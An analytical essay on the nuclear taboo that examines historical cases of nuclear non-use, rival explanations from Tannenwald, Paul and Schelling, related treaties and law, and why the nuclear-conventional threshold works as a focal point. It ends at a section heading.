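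Nixon did not want the cancellation to look like weakness, so he ordered a secret worldwide alert from 13 to 30 October. In the last days of the alert, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew over Alaska. Neither Moscow nor Hanoi made concessions, but China put its own forces on alert.

By spring 1972 the military argument for using nuclear weapons was stronger. North Vietnam had invaded the South with tanks and large infantry formations, the kind of army the JASON scientists thought nuclear weapons could defeat. On 25 April Nixon told Kissinger that he was interested in using "a nuclear bomb" instead of bombing North Vietnam's dikes. He assumed it would kill fewer civilians and still have a powerful psychological effect. Kissinger and other advisers had reservations, and Nixon dropped the idea. American conventional bombing helped stop the offensive.

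The implied threat remained, but it achieved little. That December, Le Duc Tho, North Vietnam's chief negotiator, told Kissinger that his side sometimes thought the Americans would use atomic weapons. He added that his country had already absorbed bombs and shells equal to 600 atomic weapons.

Burr and Kimball credit the taboo with helping to restrain Nixon, but they define it to include doubts about the military usefulness of nuclear weapons and fear of a wider war, as well as moral objections. Under that definition, almost any reason for not using nuclear weapons counts as part of the taboo.

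The defeat itself tested nuclear restraint even less. The North Vietnamese columns driving down the roads to Saigon in spring 1975 were excellent targets, but American troops had left two years earlier and Congress had forbidden further combat in Indochina. The United States did not use even conventional bombs to save its ally.

### Israel, China, Britain and the Soviet Union

Israel had much more to lose in October 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise on the 6th, and Syrian tanks came close to breaking through on the Golan Heights, a few miles above Israeli towns. Schelling considers the Egyptian armies that had crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai "perfect targets for nuclear attack", because no civilians were nearby. Neither attacker had nuclear weapons, though the Soviet Union backed both. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the ministers involved, told the historian Avner Cohen in 2008,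 35 years after the event, that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration on the second day, and that the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. If he was right, Meir turned down a nuclear option when it had a clear military purpose and the war was going badly. Within days Israeli reserves had stopped the Syrian advance, and by the ceasefire Israeli troops were on the Egyptian side of the canal.

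China invaded Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for overthrowing the Cambodian government, a Chinese ally. Chinese troops took several border towns but suffered heavy losses and left after a month, while Vietnam stayed in Cambodia for another decade. The case provides little evidence about restraint because China had other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. Beijing could withdraw and claim that it had taught Vietnam a lesson. Vietnamese forces in the border hills were poor targets, and a nuclear strike would have risked retaliation from the Soviet Union, a much stronger nuclear power that had signed a treaty with Vietnam three months earlier.

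In the 1982 Falklands War, Britain's possible nuclear targets included Argentina's fleet at sea and its air bases on the mainland. Argentina had no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed protector, and some British warships sailed with nuclear depth charges on board. But the islands had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and lay 8,000 miles from London, and Britain recaptured them in ten weeks by conventional means. Schelling writes that Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, did not consider using nuclear weapons against ships. Argentina was willing to attack a nuclear-armed state, presumably because it believed Britain would not use its nuclear weapons. Britain won, so the war cannot show how a nuclear-armed government behaves in defeat.

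Schelling finds Afghanistan the "most astonishing" case, because the Soviet Union fought there for nine years and lost about 15,000 soldiers without using a nuclear weapon. Soviet restraint seems less astonishing given the available targets. The resistance fought in small bands in the mountains and had bases across the border in Pakistan, an American partner. Fallout could have reached Soviet Central Asia. Nuclear retaliation was unlikely unless the war spread, but the Soviet army would have gained little from a nuclear strike even if no one retaliated.

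### Russia in Ukraine

Russia made nuclear threats from the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences they have never seen". The United States did not raise its nuclear alert level and postponed a missile test. *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald, 2022) cites this response as some evidence that the taboo was holding.

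That autumn the war turned against Russia. In September Ukrainian troops recaptured most of the Kharkiv region. Putin called up 300,000 reservists, promised to defend Russian territory with every available means and added that this was not a bluff. On 30 September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. Six weeks later his army withdrew from the city of Kherson, the capital of one of those regions, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons even though it now claimed the city as its own territory.

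American officials thought Vladimir Putin might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. President Joe Biden said in October 2022 that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon so directly since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. William Burns, who directed the CIA at the time, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of tactical nuclear use. The New York Times reported that the agency put the chance at 50 percent or higher in one scenario, in which Russian lines collapsed and Ukraine looked able to retake Crimea. Instead, Russia retreated across the Dnipro river in fairly good order and held its line there.

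A nuclear strike would probably not have reversed Russia's retreats, because Ukrainian troops were dispersed, and in Gifford's model most of a dispersed brigade can still fight after a 10-kiloton strike. Its main value would have been to terrify Kyiv and its supporters. But Washington had warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and Russia still had conventional options, including the new reservists. Russia also needed China and India as customers. In November 2022 the G20, which includes all three countries, agreed that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". In *Nuclear weapons – the elephant in the room in Ukraine peace talks*, Eblenkamp (2026) argues that Europe should turn that statement into a binding commitment.

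In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Kursk, an undisputed Russian region, and seized several hundred square miles. It was the first ground invasion of Russia since the Second World War. Russia changed its nuclear doctrine that autumn but fought with conventional forces and North Korean help, and by the following spring it had driven the Ukrainians out of nearly all of the area. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers that belonged to Russia's nuclear forces.

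Russia has accepted setbacks in Ukraine without using nuclear weapons, but the war continues and Russia has not accepted defeat. In December 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe described the war as "virtually a strategic stalemate", according to *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026). Ukraine is striking Moscow and St Petersburg with long-range weapons, while Russia demands parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that its army has failed to capture. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November ended without a breakthrough, and *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reported on 4 December that the next round had no date.

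### The United States and Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 7 April, demanding a deal, President Donald Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again". The Arms Control Association, in *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026), thought he could be threatening massive conventional bombing or making a veiled nuclear threat. Von Hippel and Mousavian, in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), called it a "barely veiled" threat of nuclear attack on Iranian cities.

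Vice-President JD Vance added to the alarm by mentioning tools that American forces "so far haven't decided to use". The White House replied the same day that nothing he said implied a nuclear strike, and called people who thought so "absolute buffoons" (AFP, *White House denies considering nuclear strikes on Iran*). A two-week ceasefire followed. On 23 April, two days after extending it, Trump ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iran and said that a nuclear weapon "should never be allowed to be used by anybody" (Davenport 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*).

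It is unclear from his words on 7 April what he meant, and there is no public evidence that he ordered nuclear preparations. But the denials matter because they show that an administration willing to threaten a civilisation with death did not want people to think it meant nuclear weapons.

A nuclear weapon might have had a military use against at least one kind of target, Iran's buried nuclear plants. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, whom Burr and Kimball cite, American military leaders had persuaded the White House in 2006 to abandon a nuclear option against the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. But the United States was not losing on the battlefield, and it could keep bombing with conventional weapons.

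The fighting has lessened but not ended. On 17 June Trump signed an initial agreement that required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). By the end of June the two sides had exchanged strikes and agreed to stop again. In September Trump threatened at the United Nations to drive Iran "into hell with no chance of survival". Hughes and Kuznick (2026) condemn the speech in *Trump's Threats to Annihilate Iran*. As of early December the talks had stalled, both sides were still launching occasional strikes, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News's *Iran live updates* (2026).

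### Losing a war and losing the state

Governments that lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan could bring their soldiers home and go on ruling secure countries. For them, a nuclear strike might well have done more harm than the defeat did. The best evidence of restraint comes instead from moments when there were targets for a nuclear weapon: Khe Sanh, the spring of 1972 and, above all, the first days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Each time, leaders relied on conventional forces first, and Israel's leaders took a serious risk by doing so. But conventional forces proved sufficient, so nobody knows what the leaders would have done if those forces had failed.

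No nuclear-armed state has faced conquest. Israel came closest, but only for a few days. Ukraine's occupation of part of Kursk embarrassed the Russian government but didn't threaten its survival. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it ceased to exist in 1991, but it broke up from within, so there was no invader to use them against.

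## How did the taboo arise, and does it explain non-use?

Soon after the Second World War, about 86 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. The belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong had to develop later. In 1945 there were precedents both for using the bomb and for leaving it unused. Bombing cities had become normal, and American air force planners intended to continue with a more powerful bomb. But armies had used poison gas in the First World War and not in Europe in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, by a group of scientists on the bomb project, suggested that public opinion might keep the atomic bomb out of use in the same way. Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the bomb came to be seen as more like gas than like ordinary explosives: pressure from protest movements, propaganda between rival governments, the choices of individual leaders,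 and repetition.

### How the belief spread

Mass protest against nuclear weapons began with fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died that autumn. Groups in North America, Western Europe and Japan began campaigning against tests. In 1957 Albert Schweitzer, a physician famous for his hospital in Africa, warned in a radio appeal that rising radioactivity would be a catastrophe for humanity. Tannenwald thinks these campaigns led people to see a nuclear weapon less as a very large explosive and more as a poison. By the mid-1950s most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

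When Eisenhower's advisers praised the latest thermonuclear weapons in August 1958, he answered that they were not "as powerful as is world opinion today" in forcing American policy. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year, and in 1963 they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. This is good evidence that protest affected testing, but the evidence that it affected decisions about war is less direct.

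Governments also spread the belief for their own purposes. In 1950 the World Peace Council, a communist-led organisation, launched a petition in Stockholm for a ban on nuclear weapons. It collected 500 million signatures, many of them in communist countries where refusing to sign was risky. The Soviet Union was building its own bombs at the time, but it had the larger army, so a ban would have weakened the United States more. Chinese leaders joined the campaign, hoping to discourage an American nuclear attack in Korea. Tannenwald accepts that this was power politics, but she argues that Washington couldn't dismiss it as propaganda because Western protesters and governments in Asia and Africa sincerely held similar views.

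Truman is Tannenwald's main example of an individual leader. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He gave up little by doing so, since Japan had offered to surrender that day. But he still held this view later, when he refused to give the armed services custody of the bomb. He said it was not a military weapon, because it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". She suspects that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all.

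Repetition builds a taboo in roughly the way that custom becomes law. States follow a practice for mixed reasons and eventually feel obliged to follow it. In September 1964, President Johnson was campaigning in Detroit against Senator Barry Goldwater, who had talked of "conventional nuclear weapons". Johnson replied that there was no such thing and counted nineteen years without nuclear use. A shortage of bombs and some luck had helped to produce that record, but a president could now cite its length as a reason for restraint. Because he was asking for votes, the speech is better evidence of what he thought Americans believed than of what he believed himself.

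### What the law forbids

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic weapons and lethal chemical and biological weapons. From 1961 the General Assembly repeatedly passed resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons a crime, although the United States and its allies voted against them. These resolutions are not legally binding, and the binding agreements are narrower in scope.

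A 1967 treaty made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. By pledging to respect it, the United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons. States in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia have since set up similar zones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts who may have nuclear weapons but does not ban their use. In 1978 the nuclear powers partly filled this gap by promising, with various exceptions, not to use them against treaty members that have none. Tannenwald argues that these agreements increase the number of places where a government would have to defend a nuclear strike.

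In 1996, at the General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice considered whether using nuclear weapons is lawful. Its judges found no treaty or custom that banned the weapons as such. They concluded that using them would "generally" be unlawful under the ordinary laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. They did not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the court's president broke the tie. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought nuclear use was unlawful in every case.

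The opinion is advisory, and a government can still argue that its own case is the exception. The judges did not say how close to destruction a state must be, or whether it may count an ally's survival. They also did not settle whether a state may lawfully use a nuclear weapon where it would kill few civilians, such as against warships at sea or troops in an isolated place.

Frustration with this position, and with slow disarmament, led 122 states to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. The treaty, which came into force in January 2021, bans the use of nuclear weapons even when a state's survival is at stake. It also bans possessing them or threatening to use them, which rules out nuclear deterrence. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the research on non-use, puts the number of ratifications at about seventy (Goddard and Larkin 2025). No nuclear-armed state has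 joined, so the treaty can affect those states only through opinion.

### Four explanations

The existence of a taboo does not prove that it kept the weapons unused, and there are three main alternative explanations. The first is fear of retaliation. The second is prudence, an explanation developed most fully by the political scientist T. V. Paul. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) argues that the weapons' effects are so horrific that using them would ruin a government's reputation. He argues that governments therefore deter themselves, even when no enemy can threaten them, and that this has built up a tradition of restraint. He gives the tradition only partial credit for non-use and thinks leaders could abandon it under enough pressure. The third explanation is that the world has been lucky and nuclear-armed states have rarely needed the bomb.

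The explanations differ most where the enemy could not retaliate, and in what leaders should say when no public is listening.

| Explanation | What happens when retaliation is unlikely | What leaders say in private |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | They use the bomb if it would help | They discuss what the enemy or its allies could do in return |
| Prudence and reputation | They hold back unless the stakes outweigh the cost | They worry about allies, precedent and the spread of the weapons |
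| Moral taboo | They hold back even when use would pay, and avoid studying it | They call it wrong or unthinkable, or complain that others do |
| Luck and lack of need | They hold back only while other means are working | They discuss targets and alternatives, or the subject never comes up |

### What the private records show

Fear of retaliation alone explains non-use poorly. In Korea and Vietnam the United States faced enemies with no nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that fear of a Russian or Chinese nuclear reply had counted for very little in Vietnam. Defenders of deterrence can answer that even a small risk of enormous damage is enough to restrain a government, an argument Goddard and Larkin trace to the political scientist Robert Powell. This might explain American restraint in Vietnam, since by then Soviet missiles could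 reach American cities, but it does little to explain restraint in the first years of the Korean War.

Separating prudence from the taboo is harder. Eisenhower and Dulles did not think using nuclear weapons was wrong, but they complained in secret meetings that other people did. Tannenwald, in a 1999 article, counts this as the taboo working "instrumentally", as a constraint imposed by other people's beliefs. Paul could count the records of those meetings as evidence that concern for reputation restrained them. Both descriptions are accurate, because the moral revulsion of allies and Asian governments threatened America's reputation, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

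The Vietnam records contain more of the evidence we would expect only if there were a taboo. In September 1967 a White House official listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. The last was to use low-yield nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in southern North Vietnam, and beside it the official wrote "virtually unthinkable". Six months later a group of elder statesmen advising Johnson called atomic weapons "unthinkable", apparently without discussing them. These papers were written at the time, for colleagues, but they don't record why the idea was unthinkable. People who have absorbed a rule of prudence may also stop considering nuclear use.

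In 1965, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described some imaginary weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would drive metal projectiles at the enemy, so that the target suffered only conventional effects. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners found the engineering intriguing but opposed every version. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in anger, regardless of where it happened or what effects it had.

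Concern for civilians and doubts about military value can't explain that reaction, but fear of setting a precedent could. The story also comes from the memoir of a man who had failed to sell his idea and blamed his failure on irrational feeling. Even so, it is some of the best evidence that officials were reacting to the category of weapon.

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, although official strategy in Europe was to threaten first use. At a conference in 1997 he denied that world opinion had restrained the United States in Vietnam, saying that nuclear use had been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. Dean Rusk, secretary of state to the same two presidents, wrote that he would never have taken part in a first strike, with the possible exception of a response to a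 massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. That was the war in which the United States had most reason to expect to need nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald interprets American restraint in the 1991 Gulf War as a sign of a nuclear taboo that officials had come to take for granted. The Iraqi army stood in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon could have destroyed troops with few civilians nearby. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand. Yet President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons. A Pentagon official said nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset".

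In *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, a largely admiring review of her later book for the Arms Control Association, William Burr says other readings are possible. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ruled out nuclear use, saying "we're not going to let that genie loose". He may have been thinking of precedent and of other countries building bombs, without any particular moral discomfort. The coalition also expected to win with conventional weapons, and did so in six weeks.

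Tannenwald answers the argument that nuclear weapons went unused because they weren't needed. She argues that commanders had conventional alternatives in 1991 partly because earlier governments were unwilling to rely on nuclear weapons and had paid for those alternatives. She makes a similar point about Korea, where Truman's distaste for the bomb had delayed planning for its use on the battlefield. Both claims are plausible, but if military readiness, public opinion and the supply of other weapons can all be effects of the taboo, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the taboo as an explanation.

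Some of the most famous episodes don't help in choosing between the explanations for non-use. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, both sides feared retaliation and had reason to worry about their reputations. Their leaders were horrified by what they might do, and they were also lucky. All four explanations predict non-use in this case, so the crisis doesn't support any one of them over the others.

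The records suggest that moral belief contributed to American restraint, mostly by making nuclear use more politically damaging and later by keeping officials from treating it as an option. They don't show that moral belief was sufficient. Tannenwald claims less than some of her critics suppose. She considers the taboo necessary to explain the overall pattern, but not the only cause, and she does not say it explains most cases.

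### Is the taboo only prudence?

Paul objects to the word "taboo" because, he argues, a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear-armed states plan for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. The political scientist Harald Müller holds that a taboo allows no exceptions, and by that standard Rusk did not have one. Sagan accepts that a tradition exists but attributes it mainly to material interests and fear of setting a precedent. Moral scruples also may not survive a desperate war. Paul cites research by Alexander Downes, who found that democracies have often attacked civilians when a war was going badly.

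Tannenwald replies that prohibitions rarely begin as absolute. They grow as people accept fewer exceptions, and nuclear use has gone from a normal option in the 1950s to a last resort. Governments keep the weapons because they believe in deterrence, which requires them to prepare for something they hope never to do. This is a reasonable account of how a norm develops, but it also supports much of Paul's case, since a rule with a "last resort" exception may give way just when a government most wants to break it.

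Another objection is that leaders can claim moral motives they did not have. A president who holds back from fear will prefer to say that he held back from conscience. Tannenwald's best reply is that several officials, not only Dulles, resented the taboo and so had no reason to invent it. In August 1953 Admiral Radford complained to the National Security Council that the country was spending vast sums on weapons and then not using them out of concern for public opinion. General Kenneth Nichols, who promoted the use of nuclear weapons in Korea, blamed opposition on "idealistic, moral, or other reasons". The reply is weaker for McNamara and Rusk, who made their fullest statements decades later, when both had reputations to repair after Vietnam.

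### How much can eighty years prove?

Tannenwald concedes that "sheer luck" has played some part, but the record alone cannot show how large a part. If, as a simplification, the chance of nuclear use is the same every year and independent of other years, a 1 percent annual risk gives about a 45 percent chance of eighty years without use (0.99 to the power of 80). A 2 percent risk gives about a 20 percent chance, and a 4 percent risk gives about a 4 percent chance. The record therefore makes a high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent both with a world that the taboo made very safe and with one that ran a 1 percent risk every year and was lucky.

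Counting crises instead of years makes the sample smaller. If leaders faced a serious choice about using nuclear weapons ten times, with a one-in-five chance of use each time, there was still an 11 percent chance that they would never use them. The crises weren't independent, since each government knew how the previous ones had ended. The calculation also leaves out accidents, several of which came close to causing a nuclear explosion without any leader choosing one.

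This is why Tannenwald relies on documents from each decision rather than on the number of years without nuclear use. Minutes can show that a president wanted to use a bomb and that something stopped him. But nearly all the minutes are American. Historians have far less evidence of what leaders said in private in the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan, and their non-use may have had quite different causes.

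### Has it weakened?

In 2005 Tannenwald thought that the spread of nuclear weapons, open threats, and new small warheads could all undermine the taboo. By 2018 she was considerably more worried. *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (Tannenwald 2018) examined the first Trump administration as a threat to the taboo. *The Great Unraveling*, which she published the same year, contrasted the 1990s, when responsible leaders widely accepted nuclear weapons as a last resort, with a new era of several nuclear rivals and renewed arms races. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber 2018) went further, judging the norm much more fragile than most analysts understood, and compared it with the norm against bombing cities. Britain and Germany both promised at the start of the Second World War to spare civilians from air attack, but within a few years they were firebombing each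 other's cities.

Russia's threats over Ukraine have not settled the debate about the taboo. In 2022 Tannenwald noted that the United States and NATO had not responded with similar threats. World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* disagrees with those who think the war has eroded the norm. The threats are poor evidence either way, since a nuclear threat frightens people partly because they regard nuclear use as monstrous. Repetition may have made the threats less effective. According to ICDS's *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), an analysis from an Estonian research centre, Western governments have gradually sent more military aid despite repeated warnings. This shows how far they believe Moscow, but gives little evidence of whether Moscow thinks nuclear use is wrong.

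Related agreements are also under strain. MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* recounts that in 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, and that in October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume testing. CSIS's *House of Cards?* finds that the norms against the use, testing and spread of nuclear weapons still have broad support but face growing challenges, and warns that if one fails, it could cause the others to fail.

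Goddard and Larkin start from the fact that leaders live with several moral rules at once, and that people argue about which one applies. A government may believe both that it must not use nuclear weapons and that it must protect its citizens. In a crisis, the outcome could depend on whether someone persuades the others that protecting citizens comes first. In an interview with the IGCC, a University of California research institute, Goddard described the older view as one in which norms either hold or don't. In much of the recent scholarship, the question is no longer whether the norm is strong or weak.

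New technology can reopen such arguments. Goddard and Larkin give the example of assassination, which governments had long treated as illegitimate. Once drones could kill one person from a distance, American officials defended "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared bystanders, and many people accepted it. The old rule weakened because officials used other moral rules to argue around it, not because it was neglected.

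They see a similar danger for the campaign behind the prohibition treaty. Its supporters condemn nuclear weapons as inhumane because they kill indiscriminately. If an arms designer can plausibly claim that a new warhead kills mostly soldiers, that argument no longer applies to it, and may even favour replacing older weapons with it. A belief that every nuclear weapon is forbidden would still rule out the warhead, but only if people could explain why a small nuclear explosion differs from a large conventional one.

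## Why does the line run between nuclear and conventional weapons?

The smallest nuclear weapons have been weaker than some conventional explosions. In the 1960s the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear projectile with a yield of 10 to 20 tons that three soldiers could fire from a tripod or a jeep. The MOAB, the most powerful conventional bomb in the American arsenal, yields 11 tons, according to McCue, Lowther and Davis in *A Tactical Nuclear Mindset*. In June 1917 the British army set off more than 400 tons of conventional explosive under German lines at Messines in Belgium. Firing a single Davy Crockett in war would have ended the tradition of nuclear non-use, even though its yield was far smaller than that of the Messines explosion.

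*Just How Radioactive Are Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons?*, a War Zone article by Lowther and three other specialists, gives yields for the Hiroshima bomb and the W76-2, a warhead for submarine missiles.

| Explosion | Type | Tons of TNT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOAB bomb | Conventional | 11 | McCue and colleagues |
| Davy Crockett warhead | Nuclear | 10 to 20 | Commonly published figure |
| B61 bomb, lowest setting | Nuclear | About 300 | Commonly published estimate |
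| Tokyo fire raid, March 1945 | Conventional | About 1,700 (weight of bombs) | Commonly published figure |
| Minor Scale test, New Mexico, 1985 | Conventional | About 4,000 | Commonly published figure |
| W76-2 warhead | Nuclear | 10,000 | The War Zone |
| Hiroshima bomb | Nuclear | 15,000 | The War Zone |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. Other estimates put the W76-2 nearer 5,000 tons, and a Cold War paper from RAND repeats an estimate of 20 to 40 tons for one small battlefield weapon. Most of the bombs dropped on Tokyo were incendiaries and fire did the damage, so the Tokyo figure isn't a yield. About 280 aircraft took part, and the raid killed at least as many people as the Hiroshima bomb killed immediately.

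### What the overlap hides

A nuclear weapon can be far lighter than a conventional bomb of similar yield. The MOAB weighs about ten tons, so its crew has to drop it from a cargo plane. The Davy Crockett nuclear warhead had a similar yield and weighed about 23 kilograms. A fighter can carry a B61 nuclear bomb, which even at its lowest setting is some 27 times as powerful as the MOAB. For Minor Scale, an experiment meant to imitate a nuclear blast, workers had to pile up nearly 5,000 tons of explosive at the test site. Uranium-235 can release 16 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so no conventional bomb will ever release as much energy for its weight as a nuclear weapon can.

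Yield also overstates how much a nuclear weapon destroys, because a single large explosion wastes much of its energy near the centre. After the war, American analysts estimated that 220 B-29s carrying about 2,200 tons of ordinary bombs could have matched the destruction at Hiroshima. That tonnage is roughly a seventh of the atomic bomb's yield. Precision has since reduced the conventional tonnage needed to match a given nuclear yield. In a 2003 test in Utah, one B-2 bomber dropped 80 guided 500-pound bombs, weighing about 20 tons in total, on a target resembling an airfield. McCue and colleagues judge the damage virtually the same as that from a 5-kiloton nuclear air burst, although they call the comparison highly idealised. The conventional bombs also cratered the runway, which the nuclear burst would have left intact.

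Radiation is the clearest physical difference, and it matters more as nuclear weapons get smaller. By The War Zone's calculations, a 10-kiloton air burst collapses concrete buildings out to 779 metres and a 1-kiloton burst only to 362. The reach of prompt radiation shrinks much more slowly. Between 25 kilotons and 1 kiloton, the distance at which an unprotected person has an even chance of dying within a month falls by only about a quarter. Many victims of a very small nuclear weapon would therefore die of radiation, unlike those of a large conventional bomb. Fallout is easier to limit. A 10-kiloton weapon that explodes too high for its fireball to touch the ground leaves about 5 percent as much lingering radiation as a ground burst.

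These differences give armies reasons to want nuclear weapons and other people reasons to dread them. But a weapon's weight and convenience are not usually reasons to forbid it, and a large conventional bombardment can kill many more people than a small nuclear strike on dispersed troops.

### Why enemies need an obvious limit

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) accepted that small nuclear weapons had left little technical reason to treat nuclear weapons as peculiar. He argued that people who called them "just another weapon" were looking for the line in the weapons' effects, when it lay in how enemies keep a war limited.

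Two countries fighting a limited war each hold back some of their power, and each would suffer if the other stopped. They therefore have a common interest in limits but can rarely negotiate them, so each has to infer the other's limits from its conduct and show its own the same way. Such a limit holds only if both sides settle on the same one and each believes the other has. It therefore has to stand out from the alternatives, which makes it what game theorists call a focal point.

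Borders work this way. The land a hundred miles north of the old Soviet-Iranian border is much like the land a hundred miles south. But if a Western army had crossed that border, Soviet leaders would have had no obvious place to expect it to stop. They would have had to treat even a shallow advance as the start of a deep one. Schelling thought the border was useful to both sides mainly because no other line was plausible.

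Schelling could find no similar border within the range of possible nuclear uses. Yields, targets and means of delivery vary almost continuously, and each new design that fills a gap makes a partial limit harder to agree on. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces passages from a later book in which Schelling tried out such limits. If ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, why not eleven? If armies may use them only on troops, how close to a village may they drop one? If they may use them only in desperate situations, how desperate? A rule of "no nuclears" avoids these questions, as "no gas" did in the Second World War. A government can still ask why it should not use one, but using one would make the war nuclear, which is a clearer change than going from ten weapons to eleven.

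Schelling suggested an exercise to test the idea. Several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicted that few or no others would match anyone who chose a ceiling on yield or a complicated rule about targets. He presented this as a thought experiment and did not claim it proved which limits would hold in war. The players have an easier task than governments because they care only about matching. In a real war, a total ban on nuclear weapons favors the side with the stronger conventional army, so the weaker side has a reason to prefer another rule even if it can see that a ban is the obvious one.

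The argument also works better against limits of degree than against other limits of kind, because rules such as "only at sea" and "never on cities" are simple too. In *On Escalation* (1965), the strategist Herman Kahn acknowledged other recognisable limits but thought none compared with the line between using and not using nuclear weapons. In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he called that line uniquely clear, easily defined and low on the scale of violence, as well as "so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion". Kahn's line made no allowance for size, so the smallest nuclear weapon was on the same side as the largest. But only part of his case rests on logic, because convention and emotion come from history. A rule such as "only at sea" might have acquired them if events had gone differently.

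### An illustration: ceilings of 1, 5 and 20 kilotons

Suppose two countries at war both want to limit nuclear use. They consider ceilings of 1, 5 and 20 kilotons, and a complete ban. Neither can inspect the other's weapons, and each can measure a blast only to within 30 percent, so a 5-kiloton explosion may register as anything from 3.5 to 6.5 kilotons.

| Ceiling | Highest reading from a permitted weapon | Largest weapon that might pass as permitted |
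|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 1.3 kilotons | 1.9 kilotons |
| 5 kilotons | 6.5 kilotons | 9.3 kilotons |
| 20 kilotons | 26 kilotons | 37 kilotons |
| No nuclear use | No weapon is permitted | None, once detectors identify the blast as nuclear |

Suppose that, under the 5-kiloton ceiling, one country fires a weapon of exactly 5 kilotons and its enemy measures 6.5. The attacker has kept the rule, but the enemy's measurement means the yield could have been as high as 9.3 kilotons. The enemy retaliates with a 9-kiloton weapon, which the first country might measure at nearly 12. That is far too high for a permitted weapon, so the first country now has proof of a breach, although its own permitted attack provoked it. Each government can also work out that the other could exceed the ceiling by several kilotons without certain detection, and it has to plan for that.

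A 5-kiloton limit would be hard to maintain even if both sides could measure yields perfectly. If one side used a 5.5-kiloton weapon, the breach would be too small to justify abandoning all restraint. The other side would probably ignore it or match it, and either response would make 5.5 kilotons the new limit and 6 the next temptation. Since both sides can foresee this, neither has much reason to trust the 5-kiloton limit in the first place, and each would prepare for 20-kiloton weapons. Schelling (1966), in *Arms and Influence*, compared this kind of erosion to a child told not to go into the water. The child starts by putting in only his feet, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

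The limits on bombing cities broke down in a similar way. On the night of 24 August 1940, German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began bombing London deliberately. The rule had depended on what the bomber crews were aiming at, which people on the ground could not see.

Under a complete ban, the measurement error hardly matters. If radiation shows that a bomb was nuclear, its use broke the ban whether it yielded 0.2 or 0.4 kilotons. People might still be unsure for a time, for example if conventional bombs hit a reactor and scattered radioactive material. But investigators could resolve that uncertainty by determining what had exploded, while a dispute over how many kilotons are too many can't be resolved by investigation.

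### Did politics or physics draw the line?

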